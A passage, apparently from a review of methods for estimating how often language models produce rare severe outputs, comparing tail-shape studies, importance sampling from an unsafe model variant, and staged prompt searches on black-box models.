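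Even then, results from one pair of small models on one dataset could not show that tail shape never matters. Using scores from AI judges, Wang found that 31 of 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different tails. Wang emphasises a higher count of 85 pairs, based on human ratings. But people rated answers from only 15 models, which make 105 pairs, so the lower count is safer. Wang matched the models on error rate alone, so some of these differences might disappear among models with the same tail magnitude.

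An evaluator who only wants to know how often outputs exceed a fixed level of severity doesn't need to estimate ξ. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then correct for the difference between the two versions. They can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search in stages. Each stage generates new prompts similar to those that produced the most severe outputs, and the stages' probabilities are multiplied to get the overall estimate. This method needs only the model's responses, so it also works on commercial models, but the result depends on the artificial distribution of prompts and doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.
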